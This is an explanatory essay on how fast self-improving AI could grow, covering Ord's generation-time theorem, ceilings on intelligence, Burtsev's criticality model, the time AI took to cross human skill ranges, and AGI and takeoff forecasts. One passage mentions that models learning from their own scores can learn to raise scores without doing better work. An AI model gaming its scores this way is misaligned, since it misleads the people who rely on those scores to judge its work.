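The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but real AI improves in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*. He compares it to the delay in feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in small steps.

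A round of AI development can take months or years. If every round takes six months, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of ability, so ability can't become infinite by that date, however large the gains are.

Ability that grows in separate rounds can still become enormous. Suppose an AI starts at 1, and each round adds the square of its current ability. The first five rounds bring it to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The sixth takes it far past ten million, after three years. With r at 2, the continuous equation would have gone to infinity.

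Ord's theorem says exactly when infinite growth in a limited time is possible. If T_n is the length of the nth round and ΔA_n is the gain from it, ability reaches infinity by some date if and only if

- the sum of all the T_n is finite, and
- the sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite.

He calls the requirement on time the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite journey. The rounds must get shorter fast enough that their total time stays finite. If they took 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/4 of a year and so on, halving each time, all of them together would take two years. If they took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the first thousand would take 7.5 years and the first million 14 years, and the total would go on rising without limit.

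The requirement on gains is much easier to meet. Each round could add the same amount as the last, or even a little less. Larger gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Ord imagines an AI that multiplies its ability by 2^A in every round, so the gains quickly become too large to write down. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, this AI never has a singularity. Another AI adds only 1/n to its ability in the nth round, but takes 1/n^1.01 of a year to do it. The second AI's ability does reach infinity, although it would take an extremely long time to get going.

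He also warns against using the *doubling time*, the time it takes for ability to double, instead of the generation time. In the example with six-month rounds, each round multiplies ability by more than the last, so the doubling time falls towards zero even though no singularity is possible.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could keep shortening the rounds of self-improvement indefinitely. So if each round brings increasing returns, he expects growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. In the older model, only a narrow set of equations produced that kind of growth.

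The theorem also implies that a coming explosion would be hard to detect. Suppose AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. The growth rate would be rising, but this pattern could continue for ever without ability reaching infinity. Both requirements concern every round, including future ones, so no measurement over a limited period can establish whether an explosion is coming. Jafari and colleagues propose to detect a runaway by estimating the exponent from records of electricity use, data transfer and benchmark scores. These estimates could be useful evidence, but an exponent above 1 might not last. Ord suggests that AI companies be required to report their generation times.

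### Solomonoff's example

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described the simplest case in 1985. For decades, computing speeds had doubled about every two years. If AIs took over the work of making computers faster, each doubling would make the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long.

If the first doubling takes 24 months, the following ones take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. All the doublings together take 48 months. Computers become fifty times as fast after about 47 months, and ten million times as fast less than a month later. The twenty-fourth doubling, which takes them past ten million, would last about seven and a half seconds.

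The roboticist Hans Moravec later noticed that speeds don't need to grow exponentially to meet the Zeno condition. The rounds still shorten quickly enough if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

No factory could design, make and install new chips in seven and a half seconds. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take 46.5 months in total, and each one after that takes a month. A fiftyfold increase still takes about 47 months, but a ten-million-fold increase takes about 65, so going from the first to the second takes about 18 months instead of less than one. If each doubling took at least six months, that step alone would take almost nine years.

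A minimum of this kind hardly changes the time needed to reach the modest multiple, because the long early doublings take up most of that time. It doesn't set a ceiling either, since the computers still get ten million times as fast, only later. Solomonoff's example also leaves out the growing effort that each doubling of chip performance has required, and any physical limit on the chips.

### Six ceilings and four phases

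Ord lists six kinds of limit at which self-improving AI might level off:

1. **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, could lose an unfair game, and couldn't predict some chaotic systems or other agents.
2. **Resources.** Even the best possible AI could use only the energy and matter within reach. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding to the others would be slow.
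3. **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
4. **The type of software.** The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power.
5. **Training data.** An AI may be very intelligent but lack the information it needs to learn certain skills, especially those that people can't easily put into words.
6. **The starting point.** The first AI in the chain may have some flaw or limitation that stops progress earlier than any of these.

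Ord thinks self-improving AI could stop well below the first limit. People who discuss intelligence explosions often assume that AI would reach that limit, and so they picture something close to omniscience. Explosions that began with different kinds of AI might also stop at different levels. A ceiling set by silicon chips or neural networks would last only until somebody invented something better, while one set by intelligence itself would be permanent.

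There are also limits on how fast AI's ability can rise. Ord thinks a minimum time between generations of AI is particularly likely. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades. The instructions and tools are only a small part of what makes AI better, so improvements to them would probably run out unless the slower kinds of improvement continued too.

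If each round multiplies ability by a fixed factor and the rounds can't get any shorter than some minimum, Ord expects four phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work. The rounds get shorter, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. AI does all the work, and the rounds are as short as they can get. Growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace.
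4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The explosive phase ends when the rounds of self-improvement stop getting shorter, which could be long before AI reaches any ceiling. A slowdown in the growth rate would therefore be poor evidence that AI was about to stop improving. Ord notes that AI could still be dangerous without an explosive phase, because research that ran ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year.

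### A finite runway

A model from September 2026 describes how an explosion could end within a single approach to AI. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from epidemics. A disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average, and dies out if each infects fewer than one. Burtsev defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

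R = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. χ (chi) is the share of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment. χ would be low if, for example, AI produced good ideas faster than people could check them. σ (sigma) is how quickly research gets harder as AI gets better.

If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to successively larger ones in later development cycles, but if R is below 1, its effects fade away. Burtsev also finds a speed limit similar to Ord's. However much research a company does, an improvement can grow at most R-fold per cycle, so the company can speed up this growth only by raising R or shortening the cycle.

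In Burtsev's main example, ability *x* starts at 0 and the current approach can take it no higher than 1. The difficulty of further progress is

σ = 2 / (1 − x)

This is 2 at the start, 4 halfway and 20 at nine-tenths of the way. Because σ grows without limit near the end while *a* doesn't, R has to fall below 1 before AI reaches the limit. Burtsev calls the stretch before R falls below 1 the recursive runway. A new kind of AI could raise the limit, which would lengthen the runway and make R jump up again. There could be several explosions with quiet periods in between.

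Burtsev places human-level AI at 0.5 on this scale and superintelligence at 0.8. When *a* is 3, R rises only slightly above 1 and drops below it again when AI reaches about 0.3 on the scale, so the explosion ends before AI reaches human level. When *a* is 15, R stays above 1 until AI reaches about 0.87, and AI passes both levels in a single burst, less than six months apart, although the ceiling is the same in both cases. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate different patterns, and nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ for a real AI company.

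The model also separates fast progress from self-amplifying progress. In the model's simplest form, hiring more researchers or buying more chips makes AI improve faster without changing R. R can also rise above 1 some time before anyone notices an acceleration. To find out whether an explosion has begun, one would therefore have to measure how much each generation of AI contributes to the next, rather than rely on a steep benchmark curve. Burtsev says that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a threshold closely related to R = 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, working from elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

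### AI research by AI in 2026

AI already does much of the routine work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company accepted into its software as of May 2026. Anthropic said the main bottleneck was choosing which research problems matter, and it has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

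These findings are consistent if writing code was never most of the work. Suppose coding used to take 40% of the time needed to build a new model. If AI then wrote all the code instantly, the other 60% would remain, and progress would be only 1.7 times as fast. Automation could double the pace only if the automated work had taken at least half the time. This is Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, and the limit will rise as AI takes over more of the remaining tasks. Anthropic's figure is also self-reported, and it measures the amount of code rather than its value.

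Chen and colleagues collected 1,250 papers on self-improving AI from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them study what they call *bounded self-refinement*, in which an AI gets better at meeting a fixed standard set by something outside it. Very few study AI that also changes the standard, or that runs without people checking the results. But AI companies don't publish all their work, so the survey could be missing the most advanced research.

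In these papers, improvement goes furthest where a computer can reliably check the answer, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. An AI that has to judge its own answers does much worse. Chen and colleagues cite a well-known finding that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. In a study of nine models translating literature, revision improved the drafts' style and fluency but less reliably made them more faithful to the original. Models that learn from their own scores can also learn to raise those scores without doing better work.

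AI can therefore improve itself most easily at mathematics and programming, which are a large part of AI research. Ord thinks performance may level off in fields with no clear way to check answers. If so, self-improvement could go very far in some fields and stall in others, unless AI finds better ways to judge work that nobody can check automatically.

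## Would a limit on intelligence delay human-level AI?

A limit on intelligence affects when AI reaches human level only if the limit is low. If it is below human level, AI never reaches human level. If it is just above, AI reaches human level slowly, because growth usually slows near a limit. If it is far above, AI can pass human level long before the limit makes any difference.

Human-level intelligence is physically possible because people have it, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. So unless brains do something that no machine can, the physical and mathematical limits on machine intelligence can't be below human level. If a particular kind of chip or training method stopped improving before AI reached that level, human-level AI would have to wait for a better one, and we couldn't predict the length of the delay from the ultimate limit on intelligence.

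### What the height of the ceiling changes

*Logistic growth* is a simple description of anything that grows exponentially at first and then levels off, such as bacteria filling a dish:

dA/dt = g × A × (1 − A / K)

Here A is AI's ability, K is the ceiling, and g is the rate at which A would grow if there were no ceiling. Rising from A₀ to A₁ takes

t = (1 / g) × ln[ (A₁ / A₀) × (K − A₀) / (K − A₁) ]

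A ceiling at "twice human level" makes sense only if intelligence can be measured on a ratio scale, which may not be possible. Suppose it can, and that AI starts at 1% of human level and, without a ceiling, its ability would double every year.

| Ceiling | Time to human level | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 years | none |
| 10 million times human level | 6.6 years | 4.5 seconds |
| 50 times | 6.7 years | 11 days (0.4%) |
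| Twice | 7.6 years | 1 year (15%) |
| 10% above human level | 10.1 years | 3.4 years (52%) |
| 1% above | 13.3 years | 6.6 years (100%) |
| 1% below | never | |

Raising the ceiling from fifty times human level to ten million times should therefore change the expected arrival of human-level AI by no more than two weeks. Even a ceiling at twice human level delays it by only a year. Long delays occur only when the ceiling is so close to human level that AI approaches that level slowly. With a ceiling 1% above human level, AI takes 6.6 years to get halfway to human level and about as long again to cover the other half.

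AI in 2026 is presumably well past 1% of human level. If it starts at half of human level, it needs one more doubling, which would take a year without a ceiling. A ceiling at twice human level would add seven months to that, and a ceiling at fifty times human level would add five days.

These small delays depend partly on the choice of curve, because logistic growth hardly slows until the ceiling is close. On a *Gompertz curve*, which biologists use to model tumour growth, the growth rate falls by the same amount with every doubling. If AI started at the same growth rate on this curve, a ceiling at fifty times human level would add 44% to the wait, and one at ten million times would add 13%. But with the lower ceiling, the growth rate would have fallen to less than half its starting value by the time AI reached human level. A forecaster would see that slowdown in the trend and could allow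 for it without knowing where the ceiling was.

### Can AI trained on human text only match its authors?

If only physics and mathematics limited intelligence, it would be a strange coincidence for the limit to lie just above human level, since neither depends on how well human brains work. Training data could explain a limit there. A language model learns to continue a text as its author would have, and nobody has ever written at a superhuman level. A model that imitated human writers perfectly would reproduce their mistakes along with their insights, so more computing power would improve the imitation without making the model surpass them.

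The forum essay *Limits to Learning* extends this argument to every kind of mind. People learn quickly while they can copy what others have worked out, and slowly, by trial and error, once there is nothing left to copy. The Romans were as intelligent as we are, yet they never invented the numerals we teach to small children, which reached Europe from outside. The essay argues that AI can likewise catch up fast by learning from human text, but after that it has to experiment.

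If AI improves quickly by copying people and slows down only once it has caught up with them, there is little reason to expect human-level AI to be late. But people have never written down some of their skills, such as how to calm an angry customer or tell which of two experiments is worth running. AI would have to learn those more slowly, without copying, even to reach our level.

There are also several ways a model can surpass the people who wrote its training text. One is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The writer of a quiz book can look up the answers, but a model predicting the answer printed under each question has to know it or work it out. A perfect predictor would therefore know more than the writers did, although no real model is close to perfect.

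A model can also combine what many people know. Suppose each of 25 authors is right about 70% of the questions in some field, and their mistakes are unrelated. A model that sided with the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Siding with the majority doesn't correct mistakes that everyone makes, but few people know even their own field thoroughly. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (late August 2026), an analysis of benchmark scores, reports that experts with doctorates answered 43% of the questions on a chemistry test correctly, while the best model answered 81%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figures were 81% and 95%. The analysis attributes the models' lead to breadth of recall more than to an ability to do science, as one would expect if the models were pooling what many people know.

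Models don't always show at first what they have learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when users asked them to work step by step. A plateau in performance can therefore come from the way people use a model, even if its training data would support better results.

The best-supported reply is that models can learn by trial and error. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes whatever led to the right answers more likely. The model doesn't need a solution to copy. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go this way. *Limits to Learning* accepts that example but treats Go as a special case, because self-play provides almost unlimited data for Go, while the real world provides much less.

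Mathematics and programming resemble Go in this respect, because a computer can check the answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026 AI passed documented expert scores in competition mathematics, software engineering tests and structured medical diagnosis. Some people can already pass those tests. The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture is better evidence, because nobody who wrote the training text knew how to do it. By July 2026 an AI had also disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane, by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. So at least in mathematics, AI is not limited to the abilities of the people who wrote its training text.

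The outcome is harder to predict where no program can check the answer. Developers can ask people to rate a model's business plans or short stories and train it on the ratings. The raters' judgement then sets the limit instead of the authors' skill. That limit is usually higher, since many readers can recognise a better novel than they could write. But a model trained on ratings also learns to produce what raters like, and they may not notice a flaw that would take five years to make a business plan fail.

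Margondai and colleagues find that people keep decisive advantages over AI in long tasks, genuinely new problems, learning from few examples and knowing how far to trust their own answers. Some of these are hard to score automatically, but that can't fully explain people's advantage, because *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* finds that experts were still ahead on abstract visual puzzles, which have exact answers.

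The leading AI models perform similarly, as we might expect if the same human text set a ceiling on all of them. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), part of a yearly report on AI, found four companies within 25 Elo points of each other in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the votes. But companies also copy one another's methods, and because the ratings are relative, the gaps can shrink while every model improves. Progress doesn't seem to have stalled, since the same report found that tests designed to stay hard for years were lasting only months.

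Human-level AI has to do roughly every intellectual task, so its arrival depends on the fields where AI progresses most slowly. AI could be far better than every mathematician and still lack a way to learn management or scientific judgement. I think this is the most plausible way for a ceiling in the training data to delay human-level AI, and the ceiling would apply to particular fields rather than to intelligence in general.

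### How long AI took to cross the human range

If limits near human level were common, AI progress should have slowed as it approached the performance of the best people at tasks AI has already mastered. AI Impacts collected dates for several of these tasks.

| Task | Human range crossed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner (1957) to best (2006) | about 49 |
| English draughts | beginner (about 1956) to best (1994) | about 38 |
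| Go | beginner (before 1987) to best (2017) | over 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner (1998) to strong professional (2018) | about 21 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | just below expert to expert | about 10 |
| Recognising images | untrained (2012) to trained (2015) | 3 |

The chess figures come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The period starts with a 1957 program rated about 800 Elo, a beginner's level, though this rating comes from a graph with no stated source. It ends in 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest any person had achieved. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove a higher rating.

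If these figures are accurate, chess programs gained about 43 Elo points a year as they rose through the human range and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. Their progress didn't slow when they passed the best human player. In 2020 their ratings were nearly 700 points above the highest any person had achieved, and were still rising.

The boundaries for the other games are less certain. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs, because they rarely entered tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases a boundary on a 2018 victory over a player who seems to have ranked 13th on that year's professional circuit, so the program may not have been better than every human player. How well it compared with humans also depended on whether it could give commands faster than a person.

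Draughts has a known limit on skill, because a program can play it perfectly. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), programs achieved perfect play in 2007, 13 years after they surpassed the best human players.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its untrained human level on five people who tried the test for the study, and its trained human level on a researcher who had practised on a few hundred pictures and got 5.1% wrong. This human range is therefore much narrower than the one in chess, where the top player is the best of millions. AI progress on ImageNet continued after 2015, but more slowly.

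Diagnosing eye disease may be an example of a task with a ceiling close to human level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* found that automated systems started just below the level of individual experts and still took about ten years to reach it. The correct answer in these tests is usually the pooled opinion of several experts, so no system could score much higher than a very good expert. The slow progress fits the bottom rows of the logistic table, though it could have other causes, such as a shortage of training images.

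### Is the human range narrow or wide?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that AI should cross the human range very quickly. By any objective measure, he thinks, the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny. An AI that took ten years to get from the chimpanzee to the average person might need one more day to reach Einstein. Scott Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, had found this convincing until he saw that programs had taken decades to go from mediocre to brilliant in one field after another. He considered four explanations:

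1. **Harmful mutations.** Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, suggested that people differ because each of us carries different genetic faults. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but this doesn't tell us how hard the machine was to design, or how hard it would be to improve.
2. **Unsuitable hardware.** Brains evolved for other purposes, so people may play chess through a clumsy kind of emulation, and the worst players may be nearly as bad as possible.
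3. **Mixed abilities.** A program may be superhuman at some parts of a task and hopeless at others, and so come out somewhere in the human range on average.
4. **A wide range.** People may be so far beyond other animals that even the differences among us are large. If a chimpanzee scored 20 on some scale and Einstein 200, an average person might score 100.

Alexander found problems with the first three explanations. Mutations explain why people differ, but not why the differences should be large compared with the gap between a mouse and a person. Driving uses the abilities brains evolved for, but by 2017 self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers. It would also be odd for mixed abilities to average out within the human range so often. He thought the fourth fitted the data best, though he found it hard to believe.

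A reader explained the coincidence more simply, suggesting that we hold contests between people and machines only when both have a chance of winning. Nobody compares them at adding columns of figures, for example. I think this answers Alexander's puzzle about averages well, but it doesn't explain why chess took 49 years.

The dispute is again partly about which scale to use. Alexander mentions the *encephalization quotient*, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to person is larger as a difference (5 against 2). We can't infer from either how many years of research a step will take.

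Recent AI is crossing the range much faster. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added human scores to the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On technical and scientific tests, the trend for leading models passed average people in December 2022, educated non-specialists in February 2024 and experts in the field in May 2025. If the trend continues, it will reach the best performers around October 2027, so crossing the whole range would take about five years.

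Most of the human groups are based on only two to four scores. The top level is based on one champion at a test called GeoBench and one mathematician with three Olympiad gold medals. The lab also left out eight tests that are easy for people and have been hard for AI. When those tests were included, the average person ranked above the experts.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* is the lab's attempt to fix this by rating each model and each group of people on four separate abilities. By late August 2026 the best models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge. On long practical tasks they were level with educated non-specialists, and the trend would take them past committees of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles they had probably passed average people, and on trend would reach experts in spring 2027 and the best performers in mid-2028. But these estimates rest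 on only 6% of the possible scores, and four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, with the best models still worse than average people at the puzzles.

Forecasting has followed the same pattern. The statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. AI roughly matched top human forecasters in 2026, so Cowen's estimate looks much closer.

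Faster growth in computing may explain much of the change. If chess hardware doubled in speed every two years, it doubled about 24 times in 49 years. Effective compute for AI has recently grown about twelvefold a year, and at that pace 24 doublings take just under seven years. This comparison is rough because it leaves out improvements in chess software, but it suggests that AI could cross even a wide human range in only a few years.

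### When do forecasters expect human-level AI?

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the October 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. This standard is stricter than human-level AI because it includes physical tasks and requires AI to be better than people at all tasks. The corresponding date in the 2022 survey was 2060, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

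Asked instead when machines could take over every *occupation*, the respondents gave a date of 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers should be close, and the 69-year gap shows how much they depend on the question's wording. The next survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was conducted in 2024 and published in 2026. Its subtitle describes the researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". They answered before most of the progress in mathematics and programming described above.

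The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer forecasts, from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does better than nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. This definition is also stricter than human-level AI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by their median date gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

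The panel's near-term forecasts may be too cautious. Experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

Metaculus forecasters expect AI sooner. *Situational Awareness*, a forum post that compares a well-known 2024 essay of that name with later events, has a table giving their February 2026 forecast as a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The table isn't fully reliable, since it misstates the date from the survey of 2,778 researchers as 2040. But Metaculus's own list showed a similar date, October 2032, when checked in late July. The forecast is for a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a person), assemble a complicated model car from instructions,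 and do well on set exams in many subjects and in programming. This is easier than human-level AI in some ways, because exams cover only part of what people can do, but assembling the car requires a robot.

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that three of the project's researchers moved their forecasts later during 2025, and that in 2026 two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier.

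Of these forecasts, only *AI 2027* requires a ceiling well above human level, because it predicts superintelligence. The surveys and the Metaculus question don't ask about ceilings, and their dates only require that AI can reach the level they define. Experts' doubts about that may be included in the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2100. But that 20% also covers wars, bans and slow progress, so it doesn't show how many experts believe in a low ceiling.

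A strict definition of human-level AI delays its arrival date most if the ceiling is close to human level. In the logistic example with the ceiling 1% above human level, lowering the threshold to 90% of human level would bring the date forward by 3.6 years. With no ceiling, the same change would bring the date forward by eight weeks.

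## Would gains beyond human level take years or centuries?

Anything that doubles at a steady pace reaches fifty times its starting size after 5.6 doublings and ten million times after 23.3. How long that takes depends on the doubling time:

| Quantity | Doubling time | To fifty times | To ten million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, growing twelvefold a year | 3.3 months | 1.6 years | 6.5 years |
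| Length of the tasks AI can complete, at its recent pace | 4 months | 1.9 years | 7.8 years |
| Computing speed, at the pace Solomonoff assumed | 2 years | 11 years | 47 years |
| The world economy, growing 3.5% a year | 20 years | 113 years | 465 years |

None of these quantities is intelligence. People who expect AI to go far beyond us within years usually think it will keep advancing at roughly the pace in the first two rows, or faster. People who expect it to take centuries think those rows measure the wrong thing or the pace won't last.

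The four-month figure comes from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which Daniel Kokotajlo leaned towards expecting growth to slow towards its older average. His reason was that AI companies began to use much more reinforcement learning in 2024, which probably sped up progress, but they can't keep expanding it at the same rate once it takes up most of their training compute.

### How a century of research could take a year

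The fast view says that AI will shorten the doubling time by doing the research itself. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 forecast, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, covers the gains from better software alone once AI can do all AI research. It has three main inputs:

- **The initial speed-up**, or how much faster software improves once AI does all the research. The range is 2 to 32 times.
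- **The returns to research**, or doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of research. The range is the 0.4 to 3.6 mentioned earlier, and the returns shrink as software approaches its limit.
- **The room for improvement** before software reaches that limit. The range is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

A computer draws values from these ranges many times and calculates what would follow from each draw. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten. They define a "year of progress" as the recent yearly gain from better software and more chips combined.

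If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a fiftyfold gain equals 1.6 years of progress at that rate, and a ten-million-fold gain equals 6.5 years. The forecast therefore implies that a fiftyfold gain within one year is more likely than not, and that the chance of a ten-million-fold gain in the same time is between 20% and 60%.

Such gains could come quickly. Software efficiency has recently tripled each year, doubling about every seven and a half months. An eightfold speed-up, the middle of the range on a log scale, would shorten that doubling time to just under a month. Even with no further acceleration, efficiency would then rise fiftyfold in about five months and ten-million-fold in about 22 months.

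The room for improvement is the most speculative of the three inputs. Davidson estimated it by interviewing people about how far software could improve on the brain, then asking others to review the results. When a reader objected that the range should be much wider, with more weight on really dramatic explosions, he replied that this was "totally fair". Widening the range at both ends would also give more weight to explosions that end early.

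*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses a different method for the *AI 2027* scenario. It starts with an AI that can do all the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and more cheaply. It then estimates how long people would need to reach each further level without help from AI or additional computing power, and how much AI would speed up the work.

| Step | Time for people alone (80% interval) | Speed-up, from start to end of step | Median date of completion |
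|---|---|---|---|
| Best coder to best researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance that no further work is needed | 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
| Best researcher to far better researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| Far better researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

The dates assume that the first AI of this kind arrives in March 2027. The first step is four years of human work, which would take almost ten months at five times the normal pace and about two months at 25 times. The speed-up rises during this step, and the simulation gives a median of just under four months. Four forecasters working with FutureSearch gave a combined median of more than six months for the same step.

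Superintelligence is hard to build in this forecast, whose medians add up to 118 years of human research. It arrives in about a year only because AI does that research so much faster. The result depends heavily on the speed-ups, which Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated partly from surveys of AI researchers and partly from their own judgement.

If the last step took a million years of human work, it would still take 500 years at 2,000 times the human pace. The forecast's 80% interval for superintelligence is also very wide, running from June 2027 to some time after 2100. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

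### Do the doublings get shorter or longer?

By then the AI Futures Project had replaced the forecast with a new model that puts more weight on *research taste*, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from their results. Once AI can write all the code a company needs, more coding ability helps less and less, because the company's chips limit how many experiments it can run. Better taste still helps, because the company learns more from each experiment.

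In the older forecast, each doubling of AI's effect on the pace of research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only AI's taste improves. The change comes mostly from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The forecasters based that estimate on how fast AI has crossed the human range in other skills.

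Suppose the first doubling takes two months. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, AI passes fifty times its starting level in about six months and ten million times less than a month later. If each takes 20% longer than the last, AI reaches fifty times in 18 months and ten million times in 57 years. A small disagreement about how quickly taste improves therefore hardly affects the forecast date for fifty times, but it can move the date for ten million times from this decade to the second half of the century.

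The full model also includes a growing supply of chips, which speeds up progress, so the median case isn't a forecast of 57 years. The forecasters are also unsure about taste. The doublings get shorter in 38% of their simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in the older forecast. In some simulations, AI goes from the level of the best human researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others the explosion dies out and further progress has to wait for more chips.

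Eli Lifland adjusted the model's results to account for things it leaves out, such as AI's work on chip design and production. He gives a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the full automation of coding, and a 60% chance that it arrives within three years. That leaves a 40% chance that it takes longer or never happens.

The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group's forecast from August, adds a delay that the earlier version missed. Companies have to train a new model before they can benefit from better training methods, so very fast improvement is less likely. This is the generation time that Toby Ord considers so important. One of the forecasters, Brendan, suspects that the forecasting model misses other delays, so in a quarter of his simulations he makes the step from automated coding to AI that matches top experts take at least six months. He also thinks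 automated chip production would make a wait of more than five years unlikely.

The update estimates that AI has progressed 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. At 75% of the predicted pace, AI would take over coding completely in mid-2027.

The group's idea of superintelligence is also modest compared with "ten million times smarter". Measured in doublings, its superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the median. The forecasters' median estimates put the best researcher's taste, meaning skill at getting value out of an experiment, at a little over four times the median researcher's. The AI's taste would then be about 16 times the best human's, and it would also work faster and in many copies. These forecasts are therefore better evidence about gains of fifty times than about gains of ten million times.

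They also assume that AI develops as fast as technology allows. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI will soon be able to improve itself without human help, but also expects AI companies to slow down voluntarily. If they do, gains that were possible within a year could take much longer.

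### What could slow the gains down

The simplest objection to the fast forecasts is Thorstad's point that bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up research. For research to go 2,000 times as fast, a researcher who works 2,000 hours a year could spend only one of those hours on anything that AI can't accelerate, such as waiting for a machine to be repaired.

The forum post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* is named after the rule behind this calculation. Its author later agreed that his argument had depended mainly on a misunderstanding of the forecast's milestones. He had assumed that they left out some research activities, but the forecast's superhuman researcher can do the whole job. Kokotajlo and Lifland also allow for some bottlenecks. They suppose that AI could make coding about 100 times as fast, but that this would make research only five times as fast, because teams would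 still have to run experiments and discuss the results.

Despite the concession, it is still unclear whether a 2,000-fold speed-up is possible. Even a perfect researcher has to wait for computers to finish an experiment, and nobody has seen a research field move at anything like that speed.

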